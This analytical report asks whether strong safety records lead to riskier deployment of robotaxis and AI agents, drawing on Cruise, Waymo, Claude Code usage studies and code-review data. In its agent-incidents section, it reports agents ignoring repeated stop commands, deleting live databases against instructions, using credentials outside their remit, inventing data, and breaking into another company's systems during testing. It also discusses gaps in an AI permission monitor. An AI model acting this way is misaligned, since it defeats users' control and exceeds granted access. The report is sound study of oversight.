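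On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, so Cruise could have tested that response many times without discovering what the car would do with a person under it.

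Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. The DMV also said that Cruise had withheld that part of the video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show officials the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interfered and staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise halted driverless rides nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024, it agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million and, after admitting that it had filed a false report, a criminal fine of $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

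The crash came 53 days after the permit, but that is weak evidence that the permit made the cars more dangerous. The software would presumably have done the same thing in the same situation before August. A permit for more rides gives such a situation more chances to arise but doesn't make each ride riskier, and Cruise's fleet was supposed to be shrinking at the time. IIHS counted 50 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that happened while a Cruise car was driving itself and that a typical person would have reported to the police, but it had no mileage data to calculate a rate. Cruise's history therefore doesn't settle the per-use claim.

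The Cruise case partly supports the expansion claim. The commission let Cruise expand further than its record justified, but Reynolds' remark suggests that hopes for the technology mattered at least as much as the record. It is also unclear whether closing Cruise reduced harm. If its cars crashed half as often as human drivers, some of the trips they would have made are now more dangerous because people drive them instead.

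Every method of matching deployment to a track record assumes that the record is accurate. Cruise's report left out that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, so the crash looked like a hit-and-run by another driver in which the robotaxi had no time to react. A regulator who read only that version would have had little reason to reconsider the permit.

### Waymo's growth and its failures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded much further than the others. According to IIHS, the public could first ride in its driverless cars in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022, in Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, in Austin in 2024. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and had driven 271 million by the end of June 2026. It began taking paying passengers on freeways in November 2025. A year later, it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating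 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though other news outlets put the number of areas at 15.

Several kinds of failure became public during this growth. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin counted 19 such incidents in a few months. In one, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Wessling reports that five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would fix the problem.

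The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while buses were loading and unloading. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused because it believed a 17 November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. When announcing a recall, its chief safety officer also pointed out that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. This is a good record on a fairly common kind of harm, but it doesn't show how safe the cars are around school buses, where harm is rarer.

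Waymo formally recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such violation in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

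Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from between two vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before the impact. The child had minor injuries. Investigators haven't yet determined what caused either incident.

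On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. In May, Waymo cars ran into floodwater again, this time in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo also stopped driving on freeways that month because its cars had trouble with construction zones.

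After Waymo resumed freeway driving, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, also reports that the DMV had found that the construction-zone incursions recurred despite earlier corrective action, and that Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

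California's freeway ban on Waymo covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) notes that Waymo also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country, but it kept driving on city streets.

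### More failures over more miles

A growing fleet will have more failures even if its cars are as safe as ever, so a list like this doesn't show that Waymo's cars became more dangerous as they spread. Waymo told FOX Business that its cars go through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If a car wrongly entered a closed lane once in every million of these encounters, there would be three or four such errors a year. If the fleet grew to four times its size with the same software, the risk in each encounter would be unchanged, but there would be about 15 errors a year, and the news would report a new one almost every month.

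We can check Waymo's injury crashes directly, because the company publishes both crash rates and miles. The table compares Waymo's published figures through December 2025 with those for the following six months, which we calculated by subtracting the older totals from the newer ones. It leaves out Atlanta, which Waymo added only in the later figures.

| City | Injury crashes to December 2025 | Per million miles | Injury crashes, January–June 2026 | Per million miles |
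|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 41 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.39 |
| All four | 122 | 0.71 | 54 | 0.59 |

Injury crashes rose by 44% in six months, but the rate per mile was lower in the new miles than in the old ones in every city. The overall 18% fall in the rate could be due to chance, but a rise of more than about 13% is unlikely.

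Other measures are more mixed. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles, which could also be chance. The number of crashes with serious injuries stayed at three while the cars drove another 92 million miles in these cities, but some recent crashes may be missing because Waymo counts a crash in this category only once it has the police report.

These rates are good evidence against the per-use claim on city streets. They aren't evidence about freeways, because the human drivers' figures exclude freeways and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. They also leave out near misses, such as when a car passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, although these may be the best warning of a future disaster. Waymo hasn't published how many stopped school buses and freeway closures its cars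 met each month, so we can't tell whether these failures became more common.

The per-use claim could well be true on freeways. Expansion brought the cars into closures where traffic moves much faster than on city streets, and the cars handled some of the closures badly. Because the cars make so many city trips, their average crash rate could keep falling even if freeway trips were more dangerous than the trips they replaced.

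### How far to trust the comparison with human drivers

Waymo's best-known safety figure is that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In data through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over 271 million miles, that is 841 fewer injury crashes. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

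People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting has a large effect in San Francisco, where the resulting human rate is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Busy streets really are more dangerous, but an error in the weighting could noticeably change the result.

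The best outside check comes from IIHS, which studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It read the crash reports and removed duplicates and scrapes too minor for a typical person to report. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. The results for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. San Francisco had 35% fewer.

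Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. This suggests that little of Waymo's advantage comes from having newer cars. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

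All of these studies rely on Waymo's own count of its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. This is a form of selection, since a company with a poor crash rate has good reason not to publish its mileage. Waymo's results shouldn't make anyone more confident in Tesla's cars or any other company's. IIHS also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

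The studies also don't cover deaths. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, as we would expect from RAND's calculation. Thousands of cars run much the same software, so a single fault could kill many people in one day, and the ordinary miles driven so far can't rule that out.

### What Waymo's record did to its expansion

Waymo has expanded after good results, as the expansion claim predicts. It says its crash data help build confidence that it will get similar results in new areas. That inference is reasonable for another city with similar streets, but weaker for freeways or flooded roads.

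Waymo has also scaled back its deployment at times. It withdrew from freeways in May, and again in November when California intervened. It limited where its cars could go after the April flood, and paused service in Atlanta. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November pause applied in every market where Waymo used freeways, though the order covered only California. So a good overall record didn't stop Waymo or its regulator from reacting to particular failures. But Waymo seems to have returned to freeways too early after May, and its refusal to keep its cars away from schools suggests that a good record can make a company slower to accept limits.

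The net-harm claim is probably false for Waymo on city streets. Its cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human driving they replace. Waymo therefore reduces injuries as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. Some miles don't, because the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, or because the car is empty, but it is hard to believe that these make up more than four-fifths of the total. If Waymo's early results had been worse, regulators would probably have let it drive fewer miles, and human drivers would have driven many of those miles instead and injured more people.

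## Usage data and incidents from deployed AI agents

No company seems to publish an incident rate for AI agents comparable to Waymo's injury crashes per million miles. But agents leave detailed logs, and developers have begun to report how much freedom users give their agents. Most of this evidence is about coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. These agents often ask permission before acting unless the user tells them not to, so the logs record when users stop approving each action.

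### How supervision changes with experience

The most comprehensive study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It uses data from sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from a random sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Experienced users seem to switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, and Anthropic concludes that they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

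Interruptions could rise even if people were watching less closely. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn approvals off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons are mostly about getting the work done, so we can't infer from them how often people noticed something dangerous.

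The increase in automatic approval may also be partly due to who keeps using the product. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. If people who approve everything automatically were 2.7 times as likely as cautious people to become such heavy users, the share of sessions with automatic approval would double from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some people may have wanted to give it more independence from the start but taken a while to change the setting.

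Following the same people over time would remove the first problem. Testing the expansion claim would also require comparing users whose early sessions went well with those whose sessions went badly, and Anthropic hasn't published that comparison.

In the sample of customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Overall, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

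Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, but a session can include many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and that each user instruction leads to about ten actions on average. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible and the irreversible ones were spread evenly, about 27% of 40-action sessions would contain at least one. Most of these actions would do no harm, but a user who wanted to approve each one would have to do so fairly often.

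### Is there unused autonomy?

The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when it released a new model. Better models alone should have produced jumps, so users were probably also learning to trust the agent, giving it more ambitious tasks, or benefiting from improvements to the product.

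Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. From these trends, the company infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

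The comparison with METR's figure only weakly supports giving agents more autonomy. As Anthropic notes, the figure measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works. It is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and few owners would leave an agent alone at that success rate unless its failures were minor and easy to spot.

The results from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive because they come from real work. If staff had stepped in less out of complacency, we would expect results to get worse, but they got better. This is some evidence against the per-use claim for ordinary failures. However, the models improved during the same months, so the trend doesn't show what would have happened if staff had kept stepping in as often. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task while doing something damaging along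 the way. The unused autonomy that Anthropic describes is therefore mainly work that agents are capable of doing on their own. Whether it would be safe to let them do it depends on rare failures, which the study didn't measure.

Anthropic adds that software may be a special case because people can test code before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. The study also covered only agents used by one company's customers, and the growth in long turns partly reversed after mid-January, when many new users joined.

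In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the type of work changed. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes releasing, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The estimated price of the average session's work on a freelance market rose by 27%. Mistakes in operating software can affect systems that customers are using, so the kind of risk changed as well as the amount.

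In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Sessions by people of at least intermediate expertise had verifiable success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. This suggests that people who gave the agent more to do were not simply careless, and that a company that limited every user to short chains of actions would hold back the people best at directing an agent.

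### How much human approval is worth

Newer data suggest that many users had already stopped reading the agent's requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

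Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when there is something substantial to read.

Anthropic paid for an experiment to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. In it, 1,053 professional testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

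This experiment comes close to testing whether a clean record weakens supervision of language-model agents. People who had seen a long series of harmless requests were worse at catching a dangerous one. But no comparison group saw the agent make mistakes early on, so the decline could be due to tiredness or boredom rather than trust. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Anthropic was about to replace human approval of these requests with an automated check called auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

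The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses an AI model to block risky actions. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows how the two checks overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised that to only 89.6%.

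The decline in attention removes little protection because the testers caught few dangerous commands to begin with. When the share that people catch falls from 17% to 5%, the share that gets through rises from 83% to 95%, a relative increase of about 14%. Someone who dropped human approval would let through about 16% more dangerous commands than the average tester, while someone who replaced it with a check that stops 89% would let through about an eighth as many as the tester. So an expansion step that removes human approval can make each use safer if a better check replaces it, but people who skip permission checks altogether get neither form of protection.

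Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on systems where mistakes do more damage. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such actions are across all sessions.

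Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve things, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Human reviewers get distracted at different times, but an automated check has the same blind spots for everyone who uses it, so an attacker who found one could exploit it everywhere.

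### Surveys of people who supervise agents

An independent survey of 203 users of coding agents suggests that people who give agents more freedom don't take other precautions to make up for it (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). In the survey, conducted in August and September 2026, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside services.

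People who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that isn't statistically significant. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

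Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how they approved each of the seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, people who gave more autonomy were significantly more likely to approve actions without close review. They weren't significantly more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey.

Of the people who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This resembles the near-miss experiments, in which people who knew of close calls took more risk, but people who rely heavily on agents may just pay more attention to news about them. Developers whose systems could cause physical,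 medical or operational harm were also less careful than other developers with six of the seven kinds of action.

These answers come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether good results led people to become less cautious. Differences between individuals explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while the kind of activity explained only 2%. Individuals may have differed because some had better experiences with agents, but temperament and employers' rules could produce the same pattern. The sample wasn't designed to be representative, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and apparently automated answers.

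When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the respondents who gave usable answers wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. If people act on those preferences, many of them would need more than a good record before giving agents more autonomy.

Surveys of whole organisations show a faster change, but they mostly come from companies with something to sell. JumpCloud, which sells software for managing employees' accounts and devices, found that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let agents take such actions without human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) attributes the decline to automation complacency.

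If the figures are right, oversight changed very quickly, and they are the most direct support in the usage data for the part of the expansion claim about checking. But Krishna doesn't say whether the same organisations answered both times. If newer adopters of agents were less strict, the averages would fall even if no organisation relaxed its rules. The survey also doesn't compare organisations whose agents had done well with those whose agents had done badly, so it can't show whether the change came from complacency, competition or cost. 44% of organisations used automated review after the fact, which may be adequate for actions they can easily undo.

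### Code review and production incidents

Software teams keep better records of checking than most organisations. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the main program. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) analyses two years of these records from 22,000 developers. This is also a vendor's figure, because Faros AI sells tools for measuring and improving engineering work. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Merges that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

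The second figure would be strong evidence for the per-use claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%, so if incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of merged pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures may cover different sets of teams or be averaged in different ways.

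We can roughly estimate the change in risk by dividing the rise in monthly incidents by the rise in various measures of work. This assumes that the number of developers stayed the same and that all the figures describe similar teams.

| Measure | Change with high AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per merged pull request | +36% |
| Incidents per large feature completed | −5% |
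| Incidents per line of code changed | −10% |

Incidents per line may have fallen because the average pull request grew by 51.3%. But this measure can make AI tools look safer than they are, because they can write far more code than a job needs. The ratio of deleted to added lines rose almost tenfold, which could mean that teams were throwing away much of what the AI wrote or replacing old code. Companies probably care more about incidents per completed feature, which hardly changed on this rough estimate. Total harm from incidents probably still rose, but so did the amount of useful work.

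The fall in review may also have more to do with volume than trust. The median time a pull request spent in review rose more than fivefold, and reviewers wrote more and longer comments. This looks more like a team of fixed size that can't keep up, as in the economic models of oversight, than one that has stopped worrying. Faros AI found that agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own, so its data mostly describe people who use AI tools to write code and provide little evidence about agents working alone.

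Agents' code in public projects gets even less human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged pull requests that agents made to fairly prominent public projects in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, which suggests that review habits differ greatly between products, though each product's sample must have been small.

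But people often skipped review before agents became common. CodePulse's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026), a vendor's study of public projects, found that 83% of changes longer than 1,000 lines had no formal review in 2024, and 90% in 2025. Many public projects have only one active developer, so nobody else can review the changes. Figures like Amplifying's therefore need to be compared with figures for similar changes made by people.

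Another vendor's figure is evidence against a general loss of caution. According to Lines, in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, teams merge pull requests written with AI help at less than half the rate of those written without it, which suggests that many teams still reject or delay AI-written code. The low merge rate could also mean that the code is worse, and it doesn't measure how well reviewers check the code they accept.

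*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of these leaders, 81% reported that their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also reported that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before engineers fully understood it. These were large companies with complex software, which would have had some outages anyway, and the survey has no figure for how many they had before they used AI.

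### Incidents involving agents

A few widely reported incidents can show whether trust, wider use and failure ever happen in that order. The clearest example is still Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, which deleted her e-mail after weeks of good results on a test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of messages and quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". In the messages that Willison reproduces, Yue told the agent to stop several times over about three minutes, but it carried on. Anthropic sees the ability to interrupt an agent as the main form of oversight for experienced users, but it is useful only if the agent responds.

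Replit's agent caused a better-known loss in July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application when it deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He had praised the tool enthusiastically days earlier, which fits the first part of the sequence. But he had also complained publicly that it was making unwanted changes and inventing data, so the deletion did not follow a clean record. He kept using the agent after visible failures, like the pilots who kept using automation while it was failing. He later restored the data.

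On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using another credential that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential for managing web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.

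The backups were in the same volume, so they disappeared too. Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent a Saturday without records of the people arriving to collect cars. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, says the company has since recovered all the data.

The PocketOS incident is a poor example of early success leading to riskier deployment. Crane says that he chose the best model available and gave it explicit safety rules, but he doesn't say that earlier successes led him to check it less. He thought he had confined the agent to a test environment, so he never decided to let it work on the live database. The agent could do much more damage than he believed, even though nobody had expanded its use. A pilot in the same test environment could have gone well for months without revealing this.

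The Daily WTF, a website about software mistakes, blames the company more. It argues that people like the PocketOS team turn off protections that require human approval, and do so without consequences until something eventually goes wrong. That would be normalization of deviance, but Crane's account doesn't say when or why the team changed its approval settings. The site also says the dangers of letting Cursor work without strict supervision were already well known. This criticism is stronger, because Crane himself lists several earlier incidents.

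He also published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its mistakes even when the account is wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and that public incident reports usually lack them. Testing the expansion claim would also require a history of the agent's permissions and the owner's reasons for each change.

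The PocketOS incident shows that the damage from an error can depend more on the surrounding system than on how closely people watch the agent. No reviewer could have intervened in those nine seconds unless the agent had been required to ask first. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway already let customers undo deletions made on its website for 48 hours, but deletions made by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to software deletions. If it had done so a month earlier, the same mistake would probably have done PocketOS very little harm.

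The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services had been down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Amazon replied that the cause was a person's wrongly configured access permissions, not AI, and that the outage affected a single service in one region. Both accounts could be true, since an agent with too much access can turn a configuration mistake into an outage. Neither account establishes whether the engineers had such broad access because Kiro had done well before, which is what matters for the expansion claim.

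*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026 but let testing continue. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The breach came from testing, not from a deployment that OpenAI had expanded after good results, so it supports concerns about ignored warnings more than it supports the claim that good early performance leads to riskier deployment.

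## Staged rollouts, and where they failed

Careful companies usually release important software through a *staged rollout*, making it available to more users in steps, each of which depends on the results of the last. In principle, good results then lead to wider use only as fast as the evidence justifies.

### How a staged rollout works

Engineers first give the new version to a small group, called a *canary*. They decide in advance which measures to watch, such as crashes or complaints, and for how long. If the results stay within a set limit, they move on to a larger group and wait again; otherwise, they go back to the old version. Rollouts can also expand by location, as Waymo's has by city and type of road.

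Developers and reliability engineers typically disagree about how large the first group in a staged rollout should be and how long to wait before expanding the rollout, according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping online services running. By the rule of three, the first group needs to cover about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, and about 3 million for one that happens once in a million.

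The group must be much larger if the old version sometimes fails in the same way. If the old version crashes in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the new one in 2, a single crash doesn't show that the new version is worse. Engineers need about 32,000 tasks with each version to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The table shows how likely each step is to reveal a new kind of failure, assuming the system handles a million tasks a day at full scale and each step lasts one day.

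| Step | Tasks | Failure once in 1,000 tasks | Once in 100,000 | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of use | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% of use | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| All use | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |

Staging limits how many times a failure recurs before someone reacts, but it doesn't change how many tasks it takes for the failure to first appear. If engineers need a day to notice a problem and switch back, a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks will recur about ten times at the 1% step and 1,000 times at full scale. A failure that happens once in 10 million tasks will recur only 0.1 times on average, even at full scale. Nearly all the harm comes from its first occurrence, which a slow schedule can postpone but not prevent.

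A large first group doesn't help if the harm appears after the waiting period, as when customers take months to notice a wrong decision. It also doesn't help if the harm depends on scale, as when attackers ignore a system until it is used widely enough to be worth attacking, or when too many hedge funds used the same strategies in 2007. Staged rollouts are therefore bad at catching failures that are rare, delayed or dependent on scale, though they work well for frequent ones that appear quickly and are easy to see.

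### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Aviation has one of the best-documented successes of a staged rollout. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if both fail, it has to come down without power. American rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this meant that Atlantic flights had to detour to stay near Iceland or Greenland.

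As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for longer limits. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). In 2000, it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out the normal limit. The 2007 rule removed the fixed limit in certain parts of the world. The Airbus A350 has the longest approval, at 370 minutes, according to Rolls-Royce, which makes its engines.

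To get an approval, a manufacturer had to show that the engines on that type of aircraft seldom shut down in flight. The table gives the thresholds from the FAA regulation, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the experience airlines needed under the guidance before 2007. The last column is our own rough calculation.

| Limit | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed | Relative risk of losing both engines |
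|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | A year with the same aircraft and engines | 1 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes | 0.24 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | Not allowed before 2007 | 0.08 |

If engines fail independently, the chance of losing both on a flight of a given length is roughly proportional to the square of the shutdown rate times the length of the diversion. Going from 120 to 180 minutes makes the longest diversion 50% longer, but cutting the shutdown rate from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces its square by 84%, so the risk per flight falls by about three quarters. At both steps in the table, the FAA required a safety gain that more than offset the extra exposure, the opposite of what the per-use claim predicts.

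The thresholds were also practical to test, because a single engine shutdown is fairly common and usually does no harm. The aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, during which engines at the 0.05 threshold would shut down about 12 times. Regulators could therefore count shutdowns to estimate the risk of a disaster without waiting for one to happen. If the shutdown rate was not already low enough, the manufacturer also had to find effective fixes for the causes it could identify.

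By 2004, twin-engine aircraft were making more than 1,000 of these flights a day, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985. *The New FAA ETOPS Rule* (Ekstrand, Pandey and Spenser, 2007), written by three Boeing employees, reports a total of more than 5.5 million since 1985. Before the programme began, the FAA had thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but the actual rate fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA gives the programme's design and maintenance rules much of the credit for the better engines. The rules probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because engines were already improving when airlines asked for longer limits.

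The FAA keeps checking after it gives approval. Under the rule reproduced in a document from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, even aircraft limited to 120 minutes must get down to 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours once airlines have made the required fixes. The rate for 207 minutes in the North Pacific is also 0.02, the same as for 180 minutes, so that small extension doesn't require more reliable engines. If an airline's engines shut down too often, the FAA can shorten its limit or withdraw its approval, but it looks for a common cause first, which avoids punishing small airlines for bad luck. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate only 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown would put the airline above 0.01 for a whole year.

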